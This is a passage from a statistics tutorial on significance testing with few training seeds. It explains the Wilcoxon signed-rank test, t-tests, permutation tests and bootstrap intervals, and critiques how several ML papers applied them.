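| 6 | {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 26/32 = 0.8125 |
| 7 | {2, 5}, {3, 4}, {1, 2, 4} | 6 | 32/32 = 1 |

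The p-value is the share of sign patterns whose smaller rank sum is at or below the observed one. For the five differences, it is 2/32, or 0.0625. Gains ten times as large would give the same p-value, because the test uses only the signs of the differences and the order of their sizes. If the smallest difference had been −0.2 instead of +0.2, the p-value would be 0.125. If only the largest had been negative, at −0.9 instead of +0.9, it would be 0.625.

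### What the null hypothesis is

A null hypothesis is the assumption under which a test calculates its p-value. The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are independent and that their distribution is symmetric about zero, so a gain of any given size is as likely as a loss of that size.

Many descriptions call it a test of the median instead. Older documentation for the Python library SciPy gave the null hypothesis as a median difference of zero. The current page says the differences are symmetric about zero under the null hypothesis, but its worked example still draws a conclusion about the median.

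The distinction between testing for symmetry about zero and testing for a zero median matters when the differences are skewed. Suppose a new method gains between 1 and 2 points in half of all pairs and loses less than 0.1 points in the other half. Zero is a median because half the differences lie on each side of it, but the losses always take the lowest ranks. With ten pairs, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 about 17% of the time. Rejecting symmetry is correct here, but as a test of the median, it would have a false-positive rate of 17% instead of 5%.

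A significant result does not guarantee a higher mean either. If a method collapses in one run out of ten and gains slightly in the rest, a comparison of six pairs will show six gains 53% of the time. The test then gives a p-value of 0.031 in the method's favour, even if the collapses make it worse on average.

If the differences are symmetric about some value, that value is both their mean and their median, and the usual description is correct. The differences are symmetric about zero if a change to the training has no effect on the distribution of scores, because the two runs in a pair are then interchangeable and swapping them only reverses the sign of the difference. This holds even if the scores are badly skewed and sharing a seed does not make the two scores correlated, as long as the researcher fixed the pairs before seeing any scores.

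### The smallest attainable p-value

With *n* pairs there are 2ⁿ sign patterns. The most extreme result is for every difference to have the same sign, which happens in two of them, once with all plus signs and once with all minus signs. The smallest attainable two-sided p-value is therefore

2/2ⁿ.

| Pairs | Smallest two-sided p-value | Smallest one-sided p-value | Largest smaller rank sum with two-sided p < 0.05 |
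|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | none |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | none |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 8 |

A two-sided test needs at least six pairs to reach significance, and all six must favor the same method. With seven pairs, the new method can lose one if its difference is the smallest or second smallest. With ten, it can lose three if their differences are small enough, for example those with ranks 1, 2 and 5.

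A two-sided test on three, four or five seeds will therefore always give "no significant difference", whatever the scores are. A paper that reports this result has not provided evidence that the two methods perform equally well.

The limit also affects confidence intervals. The R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the manual page for the test in the statistical language R, describes an estimate and its confidence interval. The estimate is the median of the averages of every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself. The five differences give 15 averages with a median of 0.5. The widest interval available runs from the smallest difference to the largest, here 0.2 to 0.9. Its coverage is 1 − 2/32, or 93.75%, so five pairs cannot give a 95% interval. If a user asks for one, R prints a warning and returns an interval with lower coverage. With six pairs,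 the range from the smallest difference to the largest has 96.9% coverage.

The number of pairs in the test is the number of differences it uses, which can differ from the number of seeds. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent with and without a searchable index of the code. It used three seeds and reported a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.003 for the share of tasks solved. The p-value could be that low because the pairs were programming tasks. With three pairs of seeds, it could not have been below 0.25.

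A researcher whose first five differences all have the same sign can add a sixth pair without raising the false-positive rate above that of a planned six-pair test, because five pairs could not have given a significant result. Two equally good methods will still produce six matching signs only 3.1% of the time. However, if the researcher tests at six pairs, finds no significant difference, and tests again at seven, the false-positive rate rises to 5.8%.

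### One-sided tests and a row of results at 0.031

A one-sided test counts only sign patterns that favour the new method. For the five differences, only the pattern with all plus signs is as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. Five pairs can give a significant exact result at the 5% level only if the test is one-sided and all five differences are positive.

The one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction before seeing any scores and would treat a loss of any size the same as no difference. That can be reasonable for a new method meant only to raise a score, but not for most ablations, since a paper would normally report that removing a component improved the results. A researcher who chooses the direction to match the scores will get p = 0.031 in 6.25% of experiments with equally good methods, twice the rate the p-value implies.

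Zhang, Zhou and Wang (2026) used this test throughout *PISG* to evaluate a way of adjusting the predictions of already trained networks that solve route-planning and graph problems. The seeds changed only the random sampling of solutions, so the results apply to those networks and not to retrained ones. They tested 22 combinations of network and problem, each with five paired seeds. The method did better in all five pairs for 16 combinations, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.031, but none of these results would have been significant in a two-sided test.

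Zhang and colleagues state that 0.031 is the minimum p-value and that they did not correct for the number of tests. But comparisons with the same p-value had very different results. For one network on 100-city routes, the method reduced the excess over the reference length by 0.82 percentage points, almost twelve times the standard deviation of the paired differences (0.07). For another network on 50-city routes, the reduction was 0.0055 points, barely more than the standard deviation of 0.0051.

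The 16 results are much stronger evidence together than separately. If the method had no effect, each combination would have a 1 in 32 chance of five straight wins, so we would expect an average of 0.7 such results from 22 combinations. The combinations are not fully independent, but chance is still a very poor explanation for 16.

In the other six combinations, the method lost at least one pair. Three had four wins out of five, with p-values of 0.156, 0.219 and 0.312 depending on the size of the one loss. Even the smallest loss would have given 0.0625, so with five pairs a single loss prevents significance.

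Zhang and colleagues then extended these six combinations to 20 paired seeds, including the original five. Four became significant, with one-sided p-values from 0.0008 to 0.012, and all four stayed significant after correction for six tests. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and three of the four would still be significant after correction. Of the other two combinations, one was inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.0615, and the other won on 9 of 20 seeds, with an average gain of about zero.

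The original tests had missed at least some real effects because they used too few seeds. One combination's p-value fell from 0.312 with five seeds to 0.0008 with twenty. However, the follow-up retested only the combinations that had not reached significance. The 16 that had reached it kept their five-seed results, so the statement that 15 of 16 route-planning combinations reached significance "in either the original or the follow-up test" mixes two standards of evidence.

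### When software returns an approximate p-value

Counting sign patterns gives an exact p-value. For large samples, software often uses a normal approximation instead. Under the null hypothesis, the rank sum has mean *n*(*n* + 1)/4 and variance *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/24. For five pairs these are 7.5 and 13.75, so the standard deviation is 3.71. The observed sum of 0 is 7.5/3.71 = 2.02 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.043.

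The five differences now seem significant, although the exact p-value is 0.0625. Because rank sums change in steps, a continuity correction moves the rank sum half a unit towards the mean. This raises the approximate p-value to 0.059, which is still below 0.0625, the smallest exact p-value possible with five differences.

| Pairs, all with the same sign | Exact | Normal approximation | With continuity correction |
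|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0051 | 0.0059 |

The uncorrected approximation is too low for up to six matching pairs and too high from seven upwards.

The approximation is more accurate when the result is less extreme. In SciPy's documentation example of 15 pairs of corn plants, two of which have negative differences, the exact p-value is 0.0413 and the approximate one is 0.0409.

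SciPy has repeatedly changed how it calculates p-values for this test. According to the oldest SciPy documentation consulted, it used the normal approximation for every sample size, without a continuity correction, so it would have returned 0.043 for the five differences. A later version used the exact distribution for up to 25 pairs without ties, and the current version uses it for up to 50 pairs if there are no ties or zeros. R calculates exact p-values by default for fewer than 50 pairs and applies the continuity correction when it approximates.

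A two-sided p-value of 0.043 from five pairs therefore indicates that the software used the approximation, because an exact signed-rank test on five pairs cannot produce that value. Users can still get 0.043 in current SciPy by selecting the asymptotic method.

### Ties, zeros and rounding error

Two differences tie if they have the same size, and a difference is zero if both runs get the same score. Ties and zeros are common when scores are rounded or the test set is small. On a benchmark of 500 questions, for example, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points.

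Differences tied in magnitude share the average of the ranks they would have taken. Okumura Lab's *Wilcoxonの符号付き順位検定*, a Japanese tutorial, works through ten differences in which the two smallest in magnitude are +0.1 and −0.1 and the other eight are positive. The tied differences each get rank 1.5, so the smaller rank sum is 1.5. Six of the 1,024 sign patterns are at least as extreme, so the exact p-value is 6/1,024, or 0.0059. Ties change which intermediate p-values are possible but not the minimum, because all the signs can still agree.

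A zero difference has no sign to flip, so it raises the smallest attainable p-value, which depends on the number of non-zero differences. Six pairs with one zero have the same minimum as five pairs with none, 0.0625, so they cannot be significant at 0.05. SciPy discards zeros by default. It also offers Pratt's method, which ranks the zeros with the other differences and then drops their ranks, and a third method that splits the zeros' ranks between the positive and negative sums. None of the three methods lowers the exact minimum.

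Ties and zeros also used to make software switch to the approximation. Viechtbauer (2021) explained on an R mailing list, in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*, that R did this for ties even if the user had asked for an exact p-value, and printed a warning. The R Project (2025) added exact calculations with ties to the development version in September 2025. Since version 4.6.0, according to the manual, R has also kept zeros in the ranking when it computes exact p-values.

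The table applies each program's default rule to the five differences, and then to the same five with a sixth pair of identical scores.

| Software | Five differences | Five differences and a zero |
|---|---|---|
| SciPy, approximation only | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| SciPy, exact up to 50 pairs without zeros | 0.0625 | 0.043 |
| SciPy, current | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| R before 4.6.0 | 0.0625 | 0.059 |
| R from 4.6.0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

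The second row is the most misleading. An intermediate version of SciPy used the approximation whenever the data contained a zero, so adding a run in which the two methods scored exactly the same could lower the p-value from 0.0625 to 0.043. Current SciPy avoids this by enumerating every sign pattern when there are ties or zeros and at most 13 pairs. With ties or zeros and more than 13 pairs, it still uses the approximation, which may not be very accurate according to its documentation.

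Automated checks at CRAN (2025), the main archive of R packages, recorded the effect of R's change on real data. For a set of lung-volume measurements with a zero difference, the p-value rose slightly, from 0.05906 to 0.0625. For another dataset, with 11 pairs whose differences all had the same sign and included some ties, it fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, from 0.0038 to 0.00098.

Rounding error can also break ties. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so two differences that should both be 0.05 may differ in the seventeenth decimal place and receive different ranks. In SciPy's four-pair example, the one-sided p-value is 0.5625 if the program subtracts the scores and 0.5 if the user enters the correct differences.

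A more alarming example appeared on R-devel, a mailing list about R's development, where a user tested whether eight differences departed from 0.1 when all eight were exactly 0.1. After subtracting 0.1, R should have counted them all as zeros, but it ranked the leftover rounding errors and returned a p-value of 0.015. In May 2026 the R Project (2026) changed the defaults so that R rounds to seven significant digits before ranking and treats almost-zero differences as zeros. In other software, the simplest remedy is to subtract the scores, round the differences to the metric's precision, and test the rounded values.

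Near-ties also occur in published data. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) compares agents that assign electric cars to charging stations. In one comparison, it ranks two differences as distinct although they agree to 15 significant figures. Both were averages of whole numbers of vehicles, so they were probably a true tie split by rounding error.

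### Power at six pairs

Since all six differences must have the same sign, the power of the two-sided test at six pairs is easy to calculate. Let *d* be the true mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed, each is positive with probability Φ(*d*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. All six are positive with probability Φ(*d*)⁶ and all six are negative with probability Φ(−*d*)⁶, so the power is

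Φ(*d*)⁶ + Φ(−*d*)⁶.

| *d* | Power at six pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 (no difference) | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.87 |

Reaching 80% power requires a *d* of about 1.8. The five example differences have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.27, which also gives a *d* of 1.8. If that estimate were accurate, a new experiment with six pairs would have an 81% chance of a significant result. But an estimate from five pairs is rough, and if the true *d* were 1, the chance would be only about one in three.

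If sharing a seed has no effect, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.41σ. A true gap of 1σ gives a *d* of 0.71 and a power of 19%. A gap of 2σ gives a power of 61%, compared with more than 80% for an unpaired t-test on the same number of runs.

### Correcting for several comparisons

A paper that tests many differences will probably find some that are significant by chance. Ten independent comparisons between equally good methods, each with a 5% false-positive rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. For signed-rank tests on six pairs, the chance is 27%, because each test has a false-positive rate of only 3.1%.

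The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, *m*, so with ten comparisons, each p-value must be at most 0.005. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but Holm's always rejects at least as many hypotheses.

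In both methods the smallest p-value has to pass 0.05/*m*. If even the minimum of the signed-rank test is above that, nothing can be significant. A significant result is therefore possible only if

2/2ⁿ ≤ 0.05/*m*, or 2ⁿ ≥ 40*m*.

| Comparisons | Pairs needed for any to be significant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 to 3 | 7 |
| 4 to 6 | 8 |
| 7 to 12 | 9 |
| 13 to 25 | 10 |

With ten comparisons and a threshold of 0.005 for each, the test needs at least nine pairs per comparison, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0078 with eight pairs and 0.0039 with nine. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only one pair to this minimum. With nine pairs, however, a result is significant only if all nine differences have the same sign. The power of one such test is 21% at a *d* of 1 and 81% at a *d* of 2.

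Moumni and colleagues compared two reward settings on four measures in each of six traffic scenarios, making 24 comparisons with seven paired seeds each. Their smallest p-value was 0.031, above the first Holm threshold of 0.0021, and they concluded that no effect survived the correction. With seven pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give is 0.0156, so this outcome was certain before they ran the test. It would have been certain even if they had corrected only for the four measures in a single scenario, where the first threshold is 0.0125. Ten pairs would have made a significant result possible even with all 24 comparisons. They rightly treat the outcome as insufficient evidence and not as proof that the settings perform equally.

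The 16 results at 0.031 from Zhang and colleagues would not remain significant after a correction for 22 tests either, since 22 × 0.031 is 0.69. Winning every run in 16 combinations is strong evidence that the method helps in at least some of them. But the first step of Holm's method uses only the smallest p-value, so the outcome is the same whether one combination reached the minimum possible p-value or all of them did.

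With ten seeds, the smallest possible p-value is low enough for a modest number of comparisons. In *GRAPHNETZ*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) compared four graph neural networks, which learn from data arranged as linked points, on three datasets, with six comparisons per dataset. The smallest possible p-value after Holm's correction was therefore 6 × 0.00195, or 0.0117. Ten of the 18 comparisons were significant, all with exactly that value. Paired t-tests on the same ten comparisons gave corrected p-values from 0.0000007 to 0.0005. Both tests found the same comparisons significant, but the identical Wilcoxon p-values did not show which differences were clearest.

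Da Costa and Modenesi nevertheless recommend the signed-rank test as the default for small samples. They calculate that its smallest corrected p-value at five seeds would be 0.375. With six comparisons and fewer than eight seeds, no difference can reach significance, so the test is a poor default in that case. A researcher with six or seven seeds can still use it by naming one main comparison before training, such as the new method against the strongest baseline, and reporting the other differences without significance claims.

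## Using t-tests, permutation tests and bootstrap intervals on two to five runs

For the five paired differences in the last section (0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 points), a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.015, while a sign-flip permutation test and the Wilcoxon test both give 0.0625. A bootstrap interval for the gain runs from 0.30 to 0.72 points, which excludes zero. The results differ because the three methods make different assumptions, and five differences are too few to check most of those assumptions.

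### What the t-test adds to the signs

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. The five differences have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so the standard error is 0.27/√5, or 0.12, and *t* is 4.08. With 4 degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 0.015. The 95% confidence interval is 0.5 plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or 0.16 to 0.84.

The sign-flip test has the same null hypothesis as the Wilcoxon test, that the differences are symmetric about zero. It calculates the mean difference for all 32 possible combinations of signs and counts how many of these means are at least as far from zero as the observed 0.5. Only the all-positive and all-negative combinations are, so the p-value is 2/32. The test uses the sizes of the differences, while the Wilcoxon test uses their ranks, but both have the same smallest attainable p-value, 2/2ⁿ for *n*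 pairs.

The t-test can give a lower p-value because it also takes into account how closely the differences agree. If the five differences were 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, its p-value would be about 0.0000002, while the sign-flip p-value would still be 0.0625. Five differences drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero would almost never be so close together and so far from zero. Whether this also holds for differences between real training runs depends on the shape of their distribution.

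The same assumption can work against a good method. If the largest gain were 3.0 points instead of 0.9, the mean would rise to 0.92, but the t-test's p-value would also rise, from 0.015 to 0.15, because the larger gain increases the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean.

With three pairs, the two-sided p-value has a simple formula:

*p* = 1 − |*t*| / √(*t*² + 2).

The p-value of a t-test on three pairs falls below 0.05 when *t* exceeds 4.30, whereas a sign-flip test on three pairs can never be significant at that level. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, 2026) relies on such t-tests, with three seeds per comparison. The paper studies a 150-million-parameter language model with 16 sets of small added weights, a router that chooses among them, and an evolutionary process that replaces the weakest sets.

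| Comparison | Gain in log-perplexity | *t* | p-value, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New router | 0.043 | 12.86 | 0.006 |
| Evolutionary process added | −0.028 | −4.46 | 0.047 |
| Full system against the static baseline | 0.015 | 1.94 | 0.19 |

A sign-flip test could not have given a p-value below 0.25 for any of these comparisons. The router result is fairly robust to the shape of the distribution. If the differences were uniformly rather than normally distributed, a very large *t* would occur by chance about 2.7 times as often, so the p-value would be about 0.016. The second result is much weaker. Kumaresan also estimated the effect of the evolutionary process from a different pair of configurations and got a p-value of 0.074. Holm's correction for the three tests in the table would leave only the router result significant.

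### Whether the differences are close enough to normal

A few runs cannot show whether scores are normally distributed. If a method collapses in one run out of ten, five runs will include no collapse 59% of the time, and a normality test on those five scores would not detect the problem. The evidence has to come from simulations and from experiments with many more runs.

*Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes* (de Winter, 2013) reports simulations of t-tests on groups of two to five observations, covering normal data, unequal variances, unequal group sizes and a skewed (lognormal) distribution. It finds no objection in principle to a t-test with as few as two observations. It also finds the paired version feasible at these sizes if the correlation within pairs is high, which agrees with the break-even correlations calculated earlier for shared seeds.

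Scores from real training runs vary in how close they are to a normal distribution. Knopov and Shvai examined 1,000 seeds of one small CIFAR-10 network and found strongly skewed scores, with a tail of bad runs. The worst tenth of the seeds scored at least 2 points below the median, and the worst seed scored 8 points below. For 25 separately pretrained BERT models, they found no significant departure from normality on any of three language tasks, though a test on 25 runs would detect only a large departure.

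Skewed scores are less of a problem when both methods have the same distribution, because the differences between their runs are still symmetric about zero. Knopov and Shvai drew both groups from the skewed CIFAR-10 scores, with 2 to 50 runs in each, and found a false-positive rate of at most 5.5%, against a nominal 5%. However, they measured it for an equivalence test, which rejects only if two one-sided tests both reject. This test is more conservative than an ordinary one-sided test, so the result is only partly reassuring for the smallest groups.

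The t-test is less reliable when the two methods' scores have differently shaped distributions. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) compared simulated normal scores with skewed scores that had the same mean but twice the standard deviation. All the tests of means had false-positive rates of about 10%, even with large samples. A new method that usually does slightly better than the baseline but sometimes fails badly creates this kind of mismatch.

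A paired t-test does worst when the differences fall into two tight clusters, one on each side of zero. With three pairs, all the differences land in the same cluster a quarter of the time, and the t-test returns a tiny p-value because they are so close together. With five pairs, this happens one time in sixteen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the scores of AI agents may split in a similar way, between complete success and early failure. If both methods split evenly between the same two outcomes, independently of each other, many of the differences will be near zero and the problem largely disappears. The problem is more serious if one method succeeds exactly when the other fails.

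For most comparisons of similar methods, a t-test on three to five pairs is a reasonable approximation, but its p-value is only rough. A p-value of 0.04 from three runs could easily be 0.08 under a slightly different distribution, while one of 0.001 could be off by more without changing the conclusion.

### Unpaired runs: Welch's test and permutation

When the runs have no natural pairs, researchers choose between Student's t-test, which pools the two variances, and Welch's, which does not assume that they are equal. If each method has *n* runs, the two tests give the same *t* and differ only in the degrees of freedom. Student's test uses 2*n* − 2, and Welch's uses between *n* − 1 and 2*n* − 2, depending on how unequal the sample variances are.

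The choice between Welch's and Student's t-test matters most with few runs. Suppose each method has three runs and one method has no run-to-run variation. Welch's formula then gives the correct degrees of freedom, 2. Student's test uses 4, and its false-positive rate is 11% instead of 5%. Welch's test has less power when the true variances are equal, because the variances of two small samples usually differ even then, which lowers its degrees of freedom. In normal simulations of their equivalence test, Knopov and Shvai found that the Welch version lost up to 21 percentage points of power with two runs per method, 9 points with three and 3 points with five.

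*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends Welch's t-test as the default for small independent samples, which is sensible when the methods may differ in stability. For two near-identical methods with two or three runs each, Student's t-test is defensible if the researcher chose it before seeing the scores.

Three runs can be enough when a difference is large. Shoeb and colleagues compared their early-stopping method with an older one and with ordinary training, using three seeds for each. Their method skipped 53.6% of the backward passes and the older method skipped 49.0%. (Backward passes are the computations that update the weights.) The standard deviations were 0.30 and 0.44, so Welch's test gives a p-value below 0.001. The accuracy comparison is much less certain. Their method scored 94.85% and ordinary training 95.03%, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about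 0.8 points to a gain of about 0.4.

A permutation test for unpaired runs reassigns the scores to the two methods in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the observed one. The six CIFAR-10 scores in the opening section can be assigned three to each method in 20 ways. The new method's three scores were all higher than the baseline's, so only the observed assignment and the one that swaps the two methods' scores give a gap that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, compared with 0.04 from the t-test.

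With more runs, the unpaired permutation test can reach smaller p-values than the sign-flip test, because there are more ways to divide the scores into two groups than to flip the signs of the paired differences. Four runs per method allow 70 divisions and a smallest p-value of 0.029. Five allow 252 and a smallest p-value of 0.008, whereas the sign-flip test on five pairs cannot go below 0.0625. A researcher who expects shared seeds to have little effect can therefore plan an unpaired comparison, which can reach significance with five runs per method.

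Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per method, because their simulated false-positive rate was far above 5% with fewer than five. An exact permutation test at the 5% level cannot exceed that rate when both samples come from the same distribution. With two or three runs per method, its p-value can never reach 0.05, so its false-positive rate is zero, and with four runs the rate is 2.9%. The excess probably came from their implementation, which sampled random relabellings instead of listing them all, or from how it handled ties. With so few runs, a program can list every relabelling almost instantly.

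The unpaired permutation test assumes that equally good methods have identical distributions. If two methods have the same mean but different spreads, it can reject because of the spreads. One variant divides the difference by its estimated standard error in each relabelling. According to *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, Neubert and Brunner found in simulations that this variant keeps its intended false-positive rate even in very small samples. It tests whether a run of one method beats a run of the other more than half the time, which is not quite the same as testing for a difference in means.

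### Why bootstrap intervals are too narrow

A bootstrap over runs draws from the observed differences with replacement, computes the mean of each resample, and takes the middle 95% of those means as the interval. This treats the observed differences as if they were the whole population, but a few runs represent that population poorly. The method is popular for small experiments because it seems not to assume normality.

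With three differences, a bootstrap resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing only the smallest one. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at the lower end, so the lower limit is always the smallest difference. Likewise, the upper limit is always the largest. The "95% interval" is therefore the range of the data, and it excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign. If the methods are equally good and the differences are symmetric about zero, this happens in 2 of the 8 equally likely sign patterns, or a quarter of the time. With two differences, it happens half the time.

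With five differences, the bootstrap interval no longer reaches the ends of the data. In the example, it runs from 0.30 to 0.72, and the t-interval is about 60% wider. The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. Knopov and Shvai note that the bootstrap understates the variance of a mean by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is a half with two runs and four-fifths with five. The percentile method also ignores the uncertainty in *s*, which the t-test accounts for with five pairs by using 2.78 instead of 1.96. If the differences are normally distributed, the bootstrap's false-positive rate is roughly 15% for five pairs and 10% for ten.

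Experiments with real scores also show too many false positives. In 2018, Colas and colleagues repeatedly divided 42 runs of one reinforcement-learning algorithm into two groups, so any significant difference was a false positive. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. The scores appeared to fall into two clusters, which may explain the small excess for Welch's test. Colas and colleagues advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and raised this minimum to 50 in the 2019 paper.

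Welch's test and the bootstrap can disagree on the same data. For the pilot comparison of two DDPG variants described earlier, Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, but Colas and colleagues report a bootstrap interval of 795 to 2,692, which excludes zero. (The lower limit is probably a misprint, because the published standard deviations imply about 75.) The larger experiment later found a clear difference, so the bootstrap was right here, but a method that produces too many false positives will often be right when there is a real difference.

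The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts which percentiles form the interval, to correct for skewness and for a shift between the resampled means and the observed mean. It works well with large samples, but it cannot fix the problem with three runs. Its limits are percentiles of the resampled means, and no resampled mean can be lower than the smallest difference or higher than the largest. A BCa interval for three differences is therefore never wider than the percentile interval, and it excludes zero at least a quarter of the time under a symmetric null. For the five differences in the example, the BCa interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.75.

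### Du's protocol for three paired seeds

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a protocol for laboratories with enough compute for only a few runs. A researcher trains the baseline and the new method with the same three seeds, computes a BCa interval for the mean difference and runs a sign-flip test. The researcher may claim a significant improvement only if the interval lies entirely above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

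Du tried the protocol on three datasets: CIFAR-10, a variant with mislabelled training images (CIFAR-10N), and AG News, where a network sorts news items into four topics. Du tested common small refinements. Label smoothing makes the training targets slightly less certain, and word dropout hides 10% of the words during training. For comparison, Du also applied Welch's test to three runs of each version.

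| Dataset and change | One run each | Three pairs (BCa interval) | Sign-flip p | Welch p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no change | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 2.29 | 1.82 (0.37 to 2.62) | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and augmentation | 0.32 | 0.93 (0.32 to 1.47) | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10N, label smoothing | 1.88 | 1.02 (−1.26 to 2.25) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
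| CIFAR-10N, smoothing and augmentation | 0.66 | 0.93 (0.35 to 1.41) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| AG News, no change | 0.00 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AG News, label smoothing | 0.46 | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.79) | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, smoothing and word dropout | 0.76 | 1.03 (0.76 to 1.20) | 0.24 | 0.003 |

No data could have led the protocol to declare an improvement, so the fact that it never did doesn't support Du's claim that it is suitably conservative. Three pairs have eight sign patterns, so the exact p-value can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and even a gain of 50 points with every seed would fail the test. The values of 0.24 arise because the program samples sign patterns at random instead of listing all eight.

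The BCa interval adds no protection at this sample size. It excludes zero in five of the six comparisons with a real change. In three of those five, its lower limit equals the gain from the single run, as it would if the limit were the smallest of the three differences. Du mentions that a looser rule could accept either criterion alone. If the methods are equally good, accepting the interval alone with three seeds would declare an improvement at least 12.5% of the time, because all three differences are positive in one of the eight sign patterns.

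The no-change rows don't measure false positives either. Both sides used the same code and seeds, and every difference was exactly zero, so each run was in effect compared with a copy of itself. Measuring false positives would require training the same method with different seeds on the two sides, as Reimers and Gurevych did, and counting how often the protocol detects an improvement. With three pairs, the protocol can never detect one, so its false positive rate and its power are both zero.

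Du argues that Welch's test is too optimistic because it gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 on AG News. But these could be correct detections. Both comparisons involve a real change to training whose true effect is unknown, so the experiment cannot show which test was right.

Du acknowledges that the sign-flip test can hardly produce small p-values with three seeds, but defends the strict rule as a way to restrain claims. Du argues that authors should by default draw no strong conclusion when evidence is weak, but should always report the differences and intervals. Du also notes that a modest improvement can be worth using without being statistically significant.

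This policy is reasonable, but it amounts to a ban on significance claims from three seeds, which a laboratory can adopt without computing anything. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but it needs at least six, because five pairs cannot give an exact p-value below 0.0625. A program that samples 1,000 random sign patterns would estimate a p-value of 0.0625 as less than 0.05 about 4% of the time and declare an improvement by accident. Using all 32 patterns instead avoids this error.

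### Three positive differences, four answers

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) report a small experiment that shows how much the choice of statistical method matters with three seeds. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on preference labels from automated judges, using either the prompts where the judges disagreed most or random prompts. A separate judge scored both versions. The version trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher with every seed, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002.

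| Method | Result | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | p = 0.16, interval −0.023 to 0.069 | No |
| Sign-flip test, two-sided | p = 0.25 | No |
| Sign-flip test, one-sided | p = 0.125 | No |
| Percentile bootstrap | interval 0.002 to 0.035 | Yes |

The source paper reports the t-interval and sign-flip results. The t-test's p-value and the bootstrap interval are calculated from the three differences. A paper that used only the bootstrap would have reported a significant gain based on three positive differences, one of them close to zero.

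Afrin and Shihab conclude that the experiment neither establishes a benefit nor rules out an important one, and they do not describe the two versions as equivalent. They also correct an earlier p-value of 0.13, which was one-sided and rounded. Another analysis pooled all 120 evaluation prompts and gave a p-value of 0.41, but they treat it as secondary because prompts answered by the same trained model are not independent training runs.

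### Using outside knowledge of the noise

Most of the difficulty with two or three runs comes from not knowing σ. The t-test accounts for this by widening the interval, which more than doubles in width with three pairs. A researcher who has good outside evidence about σ can avoid much of this widening by using a Bayesian estimate, which combines the new data with a prior distribution (what earlier evidence suggests).

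A convenient prior for the standard deviation of the paired differences has two numbers: a best guess *s*₀, and a weight ν₀ that states how many degrees of freedom the guess is worth. If the researcher assumes nothing in advance about the gain itself, the combined variance is

*s*²(combined) = (ν₀*s*₀² + (*n* − 1)*s*²) / (ν₀ + *n* − 1).

The 95% interval for the gain is the mean difference plus or minus *t* × *s*(combined)/√*n*, where *t* has ν₀ + *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. With ν₀ = 0, this is the ordinary t-interval. The calculation is nearly the same as pooling the noise estimate over several methods, but it can also use evidence from other papers.

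Suppose earlier runs of similar methods suggest that σ is 0.20 and that shared seeds have no effect. The differences should then have a standard deviation of about 0.28. We can give this guess 12 degrees of freedom, the number that six methods with three runs each would provide.

| Data | Ordinary t-interval | Interval with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, 0.5 | none | −0.12 to 1.12 |
| Three pairs, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 | −0.15 to 1.35 | 0.25 to 0.95 |
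| All five pairs | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

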